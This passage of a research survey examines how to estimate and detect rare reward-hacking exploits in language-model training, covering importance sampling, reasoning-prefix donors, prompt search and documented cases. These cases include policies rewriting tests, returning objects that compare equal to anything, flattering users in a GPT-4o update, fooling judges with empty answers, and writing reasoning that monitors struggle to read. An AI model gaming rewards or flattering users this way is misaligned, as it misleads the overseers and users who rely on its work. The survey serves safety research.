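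Suppose the policy writes an exploit once in 100,000 responses. A direct sample of 1,000 responses will contain no examples 99% of the time. A generator that writes the exploit 20% of the time would produce about 200 examples in 1,000 responses. If each example has a weight of 0.00001/0.2, or 0.00005, the estimate is $200 \times 0.00005 / 1{,}000$, which is one in 100,000. Its standard error is about 6% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 25 million responses to match that precision.

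*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure how often chat models comply with harmful requests. The generator is the same chat model with a fixed vector added to its activations, which makes compliance more likely. The generator can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. The probabilities of later tokens are then the same under both and cancel, so only the opening tokens affect the weight.

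On 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally agreed with direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. Direct sampling used 10,000 samples per request, so it could not confirm rates much lower than one in 10,000.

### When the generator misses a route

Suppose a policy exploits a test suite once in 10,000 responses. In 99% of those cases it reasons normally and writes a careless shortcut that happens to pass. In the other 1% it first reasons about how to fool the tests. A generator trained to cheat reasons about fooling the tests in half its responses, but writes the careless shortcut only once in a million.

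Each deliberate exploit has a weight of $0.000001/0.5$, or 0.000002. A sample of 1,000 responses contains about 500 of them and usually no careless ones, so the estimate is one in a million, 100 times too low. About once in 1,000 repetitions, a careless exploit appears with a weight of 99, and the estimate jumps to nearly 10%, about 1,000 times too high. These rare jumps make the average estimate correct, but a developer who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get the low figure.

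The usual sample also gives no warning, because all 500 weights are identical and the estimate looks precise. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the estimate's variance, relative to the square of the true rate, into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{\mu})}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the generator's responses that are exploits, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of exploits differs from the policy's. In the example, the first term is 1 and the second is about 980,000, so the standard error is 31 times the true rate. A generator that took each route 25% of the time would have a standard error of about 5% of the true rate. The generator has to cover both routes, but it does not need to match the policy's proportions.

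Long responses make good coverage harder because the weight is a product over tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at every token, the weight changes by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 tokens.

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a KL penalty that discourages it from concentrating on a few routes to that event. A $\chi^2$ penalty would target the variance more directly, but the largest contributions to $\chi^2$ come from routes that the copy rarely samples, so estimates of $\chi^2$ from a training batch tend to be too low. They adjust the KL penalty according to how much the observed weights vary, but warn that these weights cannot prove that the copy has covered every route.

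The method was tested mainly on whether a chosen token appears in a short text, because the true rate can be calculated accurately from the model's next-token probabilities. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, each estimate took 128 samples after training. On average, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. The training signal in these tests directly favoured the chosen token wherever it might appear. Most exploits have no such obvious signal, and if a signal leaves out some routes to an exploit, the KL penalty cannot recover them.

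### A copy that supplies the reasoning

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, applied importance sampling to reward exploits in *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026). Each programming problem in the study had a verifier with one known flaw. For example, one verifier skipped every test if the code contained a certain comment. A second verifier without these flaws checked whether passing solutions were genuine. Each problem also included a hint describing the flaw.

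The policy was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on 14 types of exploit and tracked how its use of other types changed during training. To estimate the rates of these held-out exploits, the researchers used what they call reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune another copy of the model, the donor, on problems paired with exploits of the held-out types, leaving out any reasoning.
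2. Let the donor reason before it answers. It still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention.
3. Insert the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the policy's own reasoning.
4. Let the policy finish, check whether the result is an exploit, and weight it by the ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the donor give to the inserted words.

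Because the donor's training examples contained no reasoning, the researchers hoped that the wording of its reasoning would remain natural to the policy. They compared its prefixes with those of Qwen 3 8B, a donor from another model family, and with reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote when prompted with the problem and a successful exploit. The table gives the prefixes' log-probabilities under the policy at the first checkpoint, and how often the policy went on to write an exploit.

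| Source of the prefix | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploits | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Unrelated donor | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Prompted Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

Any particular five words are improbable, so it is useful to compare prefixes of equal length. A gap of 13 in natural log probability means that the policy was about 440,000 times more likely to produce a typical five-word prefix written by its copy than one written by Claude. The copy's prefixes also led to exploits about eight times as often as Claude's.

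The comparison with the unrelated donor is less fair. The exploit often appeared only halfway through Qwen's reasoning or later, so EleutherAI cut the text to begin at that point. Text from the middle of an argument is an unlikely opening, which may explain some of the gap in log-probability.

The researchers did not compare these methods with an attacker trained to find prefixes that are both natural and likely to lead to exploits. They expect such an attacker would find more natural prefixes but need much more compute.

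### Estimates that began far too low

To check the estimates, EleutherAI also sampled the policy directly, with up to 64 attempts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

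Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They were also very noisy. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. Each early estimate typically depended on only one to ten successful exploits, whose weights varied widely.

The later estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible for a rate. Importance sampling can produce such estimates because it averages weights, which can be far greater than 1 when the policy is much more likely than the donor to write a prefix.

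Direct sampling was more useful even at the first checkpoint, where it found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. With 8,192 responses per step, as in Huang and colleagues' run, that rate implies about two exploits per step, while the importance-sampling estimate implies one every 40,000 steps. A developer who relied on that estimate would have ruled out exploits that training would reward almost immediately.

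Four of the more complicated exploit types did not appear in direct sampling until checkpoint 25. One requires code that monitors the verifier as it runs and reads the expected answers from memory. For the four types together, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%, but at checkpoint 44 it was again five times too low. The method may work better for exploits that a policy is unlikely to write by accident. But the estimates for all types improved around checkpoint 25, and the earlier estimates for these four cannot be checked because there is no measured rate to compare them with.

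### Exploits without stated intent

EleutherAI traced the early underestimates to how the policy's exploits arose. It took the exploits found by direct sampling and searched their reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 35 of 56 exploits had no such words in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 32 of 192, but in the rest, the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

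The donor's prefixes, in contrast, often introduced the exploit within the first four words. They therefore covered the deliberate route and missed the ordinary reasoning that led to most early exploits, as in the two-route example. Natural wording did not prevent this, because a prefix can sound much like the policy and still begin a line of reasoning that the policy rarely follows.

Some of the flaws are easy to exploit by accident. One verifier automatically passed programs that ran for more than 100 milliseconds, so code could pass just by being slow. EleutherAI excluded this type and another like it from its main analyses. The hints may have made other types easy to exploit by accident too, because a policy could treat a description of the flaw as part of the task.

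A word search is a rough test of intent, since a policy can plan to fool a verifier without using any of the listed words. Still, the result suggests that asking a language model to reason about cheating and collecting its answers would tend to miss the careless exploits. Training can reinforce these just as easily as deliberate ones, because the reward doesn't depend on the policy's reasoning.

To avoid the mismatch between two models, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the policy and devotes more of the sampling budget to responses that begin promisingly. The method still needs a way to judge which beginnings are promising. If it judged them by whether they mention cheating, the budget would again go to deliberate exploits.

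### Predicting exploits from the trend

An estimate can be far from the true rate and still rise at the right time. EleutherAI therefore fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the policy would later use a type of exploit more than 10% of the time. The policy passed that threshold in six of the 16 cases. The table gives the AUROC for cutoffs after about 5 and about 13 training steps.

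| Method | First cutoff | Second cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes from a copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prefixes from an unrelated donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Prefixes from prompted Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last row measures the probability the policy assigns to a finished exploit placed directly after the problem, with no reasoning in between. This probability predicted no better than chance. For a policy that reasons first, a search that scores only final answers may therefore misidentify which ones the policy could plausibly produce.

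The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because eight of the ten cases below the threshold came from control models, which had quite different training data and had not been trained on these exploits. A predictor given only which model had received exploit training would have scored an AUROC of 0.90. To do better, a method had to distinguish types of exploit within the same model, and only two types in the exploit-trained model stayed below the threshold. EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was too easy to support a general conclusion. The ranking of the methods is more informative, since they all faced the same task and the other three scored below 0.90 at both cutoffs.

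All of these models learned by supervised fine-tuning, as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. EleutherAI chose it because it was cheaper and more predictable, and because the group's reinforcement-learning code had technical problems. *Investigating reward hacking* describes the group's earlier work, in which it had also found it unexpectedly difficult to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning.

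The experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so it trained the model on exploits whether or not the model would have written them. It therefore does not test whether the estimated rate would predict the emergence of exploits in a reinforcement-learning run.

### Searching for natural prompts

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit lab Transluce, use similar mathematics to search for prompts. They train a language model, the investigator, to write realistic prompts that make a target model show some unwanted behaviour. At first almost no prompt succeeds, so a reward for success alone would give the investigator nothing to learn from.

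Their solution is the propensity bound, or PRBO. For each prompt $x$, a steered generator $q$ that shows the behaviour more readily than the target $p$ writes a response $y$. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) sets out, the investigator then receives the reward

$$\lambda S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)$$

where $S$ scores how strongly the response shows the behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that score. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and the generator always writes the same response, with a score of 1. If the target would write this response once in a million times after one prompt and once in 1,000 times after another, the rewards are −3.8 and 3.1. A few direct samples would probably show no difference between the prompts, but the reward clearly favours the second.

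The average reward is a lower bound on $\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}]$, which measures how often and how strongly the target shows the behaviour. If the generator misses the way the target usually produces the behaviour, the bound is too low, much as an importance-sampling estimate would be. The average reward also equals $\lambda$ times the objective of a KL-regularised attacker with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, except that the attacker changes the responses to a given prompt, while the investigator changes the prompt.

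A later version also samples a response from the target, takes the higher of the two rewards, and subtracts $\log 2$ so that the result remains a lower bound on average. The target's own responses become more useful once the investigator has found prompts that work.

According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab, the investigators found previously unknown behaviours in several large open models. One model encouraged self-harm in response to an ordinary-seeming prompt. This is good evidence that the method finds natural prompts people might overlook. It is less relevant to predicting reward exploits, because the developer has already chosen the training prompts and needs to know what the policy will write in response.

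*BLOOM-WILT* compares searching over outputs with searching over prompts. Its output search combines the model's usual next-token probabilities with those the model gives when told to show the unwanted behaviour, and excludes any token whose usual probability is too low. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B, the output search raised the average score for the behaviour from 51% to 99.5%, while the best method that changed only the prompts reached 66%. The average token probability of the responses did not fall.

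But high token probabilities do not mean that the behaviour is common, since the score was only 23.5% without any optimisation. A developer could use importance weights to estimate the true rate, except that the search can never produce an exploit that needs an excluded token. The estimate would leave out those exploits' share of the rate, however many samples the developer drew. A strict limit on improbable tokens is therefore useful for finding readable examples but unsuitable for measuring how often they occur.

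### Extrapolating to many more prompts

Similar prompts can elicit the same behavior at very different rates. In one of Angell and colleagues' tests, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply with a harmful request rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings. A test on a few hundred prompts can easily miss a wording that elicits the behavior often.

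Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from prompts they have not tested. They measure each tested prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour, and convert this probability $p$ to a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, extreme value theory suggests that for large $n$ it often follows a straight line,

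$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The value of $-\log p$ then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If every further tenfold increase in $n$ also multiplies this value by two-thirds, one prompt in 10,000 will reach a probability of about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach about 1.7%.

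Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on prompts that asked Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled responses, three out of four forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

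This method extrapolates over prompts and needs each prompt's output probability. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also concerns prompts, because only the input varies there and the model's output is a single, deterministic token. Neither method directly measures how often a policy will write a rare exploit for a particular training problem.

A developer could still use the forecast to judge whether a large training set is likely to contain a few problems on which the policy exploits the reward unusually often. Those few problems might have a disproportionate effect, since hacking on one problem can spread to others, as in the SimHack simulations. But the forecast assumes that the model stays fixed and that the untested prompts resemble the tested ones. During training, the model changes as soon as it starts to learn from its rewards.

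## Exploits observed in training runs and deployed models

Restricting the search to likely outputs assumes that a trained policy stays fluent and close to its starting point. Documented exploits only partly support this assumption. Flattery and padding are ordinary text that policies write even before reinforcement learning. Empty answers and tampered tests can be just as fluent, but most starting policies almost never produce them, and a few other exploits are unreadable.

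The table shows how three kinds of restricted search would probably treat each exploit. It assumes that the KL-regularised attacker starts from the policy and trains under the same conditions as the planned run.

| Exploit | Perplexity limit | Minimum probability under the starting policy | KL-regularised attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, flattery, overconfidence | Keeps | Keeps | Finds |
| Empty openers that a judge accepts | Keeps most | Often drops | Finds if it samples them or reaches them gradually |
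| Tampering with tests | Keeps | Drops, unless fine-tuning has taught it | Finds if it samples them |
| Gibberish | Drops most, but may keep repetition | Drops | Usually misses under a strong penalty |

### Length, flattery and overconfidence

In the most familiar exploits, a policy does more of something it already does. In the Auditor experiments described earlier, ordinary training roughly doubled the share of sycophantic answers and more than doubled answer length.

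*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly reward models still favour such answers. It tested four recent reward models, all at or near the top of a public ranking, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

The sycophancy test used questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. With the suggestion added, the reward models preferred the user's wrong answer 23.7% to 63.3% of the time. The rate was 30.8% for the Skywork Llama model that TOMPA fooled with gibberish, so a single reward model can have both fluent and unreadable exploits.

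All five reward models also scored wrong answers higher without the opening phrase "I'm not entirely sure" than with it. When the correct answer began with that phrase and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by dropping its hedges, whether or not its answer was correct.

The results for length were less predictable. Fein and colleagues took a set of school arithmetic problems and compared a wrong answer to each with a correct answer of about 170 words, and with the same correct answer padded to about 480 words. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer models chose it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A developer who searches only for padded answers could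 miss short wrong answers that score higher than long correct ones.

Fein and colleagues also measured how each reward correlated with how typical the text was of one language model relative to nine others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. If a reward model favours the policy's own style, a search that penalises improbable text will not counter that bias and may reinforce it.

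A simple edit to the reward models' internal activations reduced the length and hedging biases. It did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

Fein and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models. But policies already write hedges, flattery and long answers, so if a reward model favors these even modestly, training will have many examples to reinforce.

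### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

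OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the update.

A likelihood restriction would not have excluded this exploit. Flattery is ordinary English, and increasing the share of flattering answers from 10% to 50% adds only about half a nat of KL divergence to the policy. A search would probably have returned flattering answers with high scores, but someone would still have had to recognise that they deserved low scores. The trial with users was a poor substitute for the gold reward because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new training signal.

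### Empty answers that fool judges

Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty answers described earlier when a training run collapsed and its KL divergence surged.

They then tested ten empty answers on other judges, including a blank space and a full stop. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a harder set, but on none of the questions in a set covering many subjects. An audit that uses only one kind of problem can therefore miss the weakness.

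Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 and 14 billion. Hiding the question from the judge and showing it only the response and the reference answer often lowered the acceptance rate. On GSM8K, this cut the largest model's average rate from 87.6% to zero, but on a set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

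The surge in KL divergence makes sense even though the openers are natural English, because many good solutions start with "Let's solve this problem step by step." but almost none stop there. Suppose a policy starts this way in one of every ten responses and stops immediately afterward in one of every 10,000 of those. The complete response then has a probability of one in 100,000, or a negative log-likelihood of 11.5. Averaged over ten tokens, including the one that ends the response, this gives a perplexity of only 3.2.

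A perplexity filter would therefore keep the exploit, while a filter that dropped responses with a probability below 1 in 10,000 would remove it. A policy that always wrote the sentence would have a KL divergence of 11.5 nats. If the sentence always scored one point and the policy's usual answers scored zero, the gain would exceed the KL penalty for any $\beta$ below about 0.087.

In this example, a run of 76,800 responses would contain the finished exploit less than once on average. A policy might instead reach it by gradually shortening its answers, as may have happened in the collapse on a process reward model.

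### Exploits written in ordinary code

Perplexity is even less useful for exploits in programming tasks, because the exploit is usually ordinary code. For example, a program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. It can also exit with a success status before the tests run.

Suppose a 300-token solution has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.3 per token. At one point the policy rewrites the test file, which it would do once in 5,000 responses, and everything after that choice is routine code. The unusual choice raises the perplexity only from 1.35 to 1.39. The policy's probability of making that choice is much more informative, because it implies that a run of 76,800 responses would contain about 15 such rewrites, enough for training to start reinforcing them if they pass the tests.

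A model that can find exploits when asked may rarely use them otherwise. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 13 types of programming exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35%. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. A search that asks models to cheat would therefore make these two look equally risky. EleutherAI suspects that this low propensity to exploit unprompted explains why other Qwen 3 models learned to hack so slowly in its reinforcement-learning runs.

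### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how a policy's earlier training affects its later exploits. The model plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file that contains the numbers, the target and a space for its expression, and the file that contains the test.

The training reward is 1 if the test passes after the model's edits, with a small separate reward for correct formatting. The gold reward checks the expression against the original numbers and target. A response is a hack if it passes the test but fails this check, so the researchers could count hacks exactly.

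Of the eight models first trained with GRPO alone, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the game, although the same loophole was open to them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As developers often do, they kept only the solutions that passed the test, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these were hacks, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. The models' hacking rates were still close to zero after fine-tuning, but most of the models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation.

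When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run with the resulting model, it hardly hacked and solved about 78% of the problems. The loophole was the same in both runs, so the difference came from what the policy had learned beforehand. This is strong evidence that knowing about a flaw in the reward is not enough to predict an exploit.

The size of the effect fits the earlier results on exposure. If a policy hacked at the 1.2% rate found in its fine-tuning data, 256 responses would contain about three hacks, all of which the test would accept. Exploits took hold at similar exposures in Lyu and colleagues' runs, although the level may differ in other training settings.

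Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack from the data with 1.2% hacks, and Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%. But Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% in a second experiment with only 2,000 examples, 5% of them hacks. That dataset contained about 100 hacks, compared with nearly 190 in the larger one, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than the number.

Fine-tuning may also influence which exploit emerges. Almost every hack by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test. The smaller Qwen model, which had learned to hack without fine-tuning, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. A developer should measure hacking propensities after any fine-tuning, on the model that will enter reinforcement learning, because measurements on the original model could miss both the risk of hacking and the kind of exploit.

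### What a KL penalty changes

A modest KL penalty often fails to prevent these exploits. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming problems with three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. Each model still learned to hack under at least two of the three penalty strengths tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

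The researchers also removed the descriptions from the prompt and fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes. The models learned the facts, but most became no more likely to hack unless the prompt encouraged them to. During reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did.

Unexpectedly, with the strongest KL penalty, Olmo 32B more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then wrote a hack. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the hack. Another possible explanation is that the penalty counts every token, so a long discussion of cheating is penalised more than the few unusual tokens of the hack itself.

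If so, a search that scores the whole output by its likelihood would favour exploits with innocent-looking reasoning. A developer who checks the findings by reading the reasoning could overlook these exploits.

### Signs that appear before hacking

A policy's propensity at the start also leaves out what it learns during training. Beigi and colleagues, in their study of precursors to reward hacking, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition programming problems with the same three loopholes. They regularly gave the model fixed solutions and asked three questions:

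- Is the solution correct?
- Will the tests accept it?
- What weakness in the tests would let it pass?

Two other language models scored the replies. The scores for judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, those for predicting the tests at step 47, and those for explaining the weakness at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of responses at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

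These scores helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. The study used known loopholes, so the questions might work less well for an exploit that nobody anticipated.

The first hacks did not look deliberate. At step 40, the model treated an object that compares equal to everything as a legitimate solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick would pass the tests but did not solve the problem. When the researchers gave the model a fixed set of hacks, it defended 82% as correct at step 40 but only 14% at step 200. This fits EleutherAI's finding that many early exploits arise without a stated intention to cheat.

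At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and changed the reward. When they closed two loopholes, hacking shifted to the one that remained. When they switched to the gold reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the original reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps.

Beigi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model had kept its knowledge of the loopholes. The model's tendency to hack might also explain much of the speed by itself, since a model that hacks 3% of the time produces many more examples to learn from than an untrained policy would. In either case, a model that learned an exploit in an earlier run is riskier to train further than it may appear from its current behaviour.

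### Unreadable answers

Stiennon and colleagues' "pls halp" summaries are an early example of training pushing answers far from normal writing. They are a borderline case, because a person could still understand them and a general language model trained on enough internet forum text might assign them fairly high probability. Ziegler and colleagues' positive gibberish and the gibberish that Huang and colleagues' verifier wrongly accepted were much stranger, and both came from runs without a KL penalty.

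*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) mentions a similar case from 2022, in which language models rewarded by a sentiment classifier learned to repeat one token. A perplexity filter would probably not exclude that exploit, because repetition is predictable.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) provides a more recent example. It examines policies that could earn two rewards. A simple language detector controlled the reward for reasoning in the user's language, and a stronger model controlled the other by judging whether the reasoning matched a good solution. One policy's reasoning on a Thai problem combined Thai fragments with broken formulas and foreign words. According to the paper, the policy reasoned in English or Chinese to earn the judge's reward and added just enough Thai to pass the detector.

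A fluency filter would exclude this exploit, but training did reach it. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a precaution against a similar exploit. Its main reward compares meanings across languages, so a response that mixes languages could score well. The training therefore includes a second reward that is zero for any response with mixed scripts.

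### Mixed languages that are not exploits

Most documented cases of language mixing occur in the reasoning that models write before their final answer. Many developers train reasoning models with rewards that check only the answer. According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), such models mix languages while they reason but mostly answer in the user's language.

Language mixing can spread because it helps. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave two models Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers, switched between Chinese and English on 77.4% of the problems, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not had this training.

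Forcing QwQ to use only Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but improved its results on one set of Chinese examination questions. During GRPO training of a smaller model, responses that mixed languages were more often correct than other responses to the same problem, so training made mixing more common. The reward caused this drift, but the mixing was not an exploit because the answers deserved their scores.

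In a more extreme example from *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German problems never reasoned consistently in those languages. Rewarding consistency raised the rate of consistent reasoning as high as 99.9% for German but made the models less accurate.

In other cases, mixing languages seems to have brought little benefit. According to *Magistral* (2025), a report on a Mistral reasoning model, early versions often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The developers translated a tenth of the problems into other languages and added 0.1 points to the reward when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. The mixing almost disappeared, and the model reasoned as well as before. In a *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) experiment, a similar reward kept the language stable with no clear loss on mathematics and a slight loss on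 programming.

If a developer can remove a habit without lowering the original reward, the reward probably did not depend on it. Such a habit can still spread when the reward doesn't measure wording. GRPO gives the same advantage to two correct responses whether their reasoning is clear or strange, so a strange phrase can become more common because it happened to accompany correct answers. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the training objective keeps the wording close to the reference model's.

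### Reasoning that people cannot read

Sullivan and Koller prove that, in training on final answers, the policy's reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward. They measure this drift as the KL divergence from human language to the policy. Supervised fine-tuning limits the drift because the policy must keep imitating a fixed set of examples.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift restricts the maximum reward. They acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, so the result is limited evidence about readability. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and give one particular wrong answer otherwise. A policy that is right 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.2 nats, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a divergence of 3.0 nats, even if both write perfect English.

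Real models have produced reasoning that is very hard to read. An outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 found fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." in its reasoning, and the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* thinks this wording drifted because nothing rewarded a humanlike style, and doubts that repeating a word made the reasoning more efficient.

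In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 increasingly used the ordinary words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it. The researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. A perplexity filter would be unlikely to detect a familiar word used with a new meaning.

Strange reasoning may bring reward in some cases. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study in which frontier models did considerably worse when the researcher removed the unreadable parts of their reasoning. Training may also have penalised the reasoning in some cases. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes.

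A developer who applies a perplexity limit to the reasoning as well as the answer could discard many good solutions, along with exploits that have ordinary answers but strange reasoning. It makes more sense to check only the answer for fluency, if at all. The developer still needs the reasoning to estimate how often the policy will produce that answer, because EleutherAI found that an exploit's probability, measured without any reasoning, predicted nothing.

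### Which exploits get noticed

Published cases could understate how common fluent exploits are, because developers may never recognise many gradual changes in tone, length or confidence as exploits. When a run suddenly starts producing one-sentence answers, the change is obvious on graphs of length and KL divergence. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, however, passed its evaluations.

Released models may have the opposite bias. A developer is likely to abandon a run that ends in gibberish, so users never see it. Developers also choose KL penalties, stopping points and extra rewards partly to keep text readable. The fluency of released models therefore reflects these choices as well as what policies tend to exploit, so it may be a poor guide to runs without them.

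Research environments have another bias, because researchers often build in a loophole they know how to detect. Khalifa and colleagues could identify every hack in their arithmetic game. When they tested whether the hacking carried over to ordinary programming problems, they needed a language model to separate hacks from genuine mistakes, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, it labeled 3% as hacks before training and 38% after.

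Runs in which nothing goes wrong are also less likely to be published. EleutherAI described its failed attempts to produce hacking, but other groups may not have reported theirs. The published cases show that training can reach each kind of exploit in the table, but they can't show what share of exploits a given filter would miss. To estimate that share, researchers would need to randomly sample training runs, including apparently healthy ones, and check their highest-scoring responses against the gold reward.
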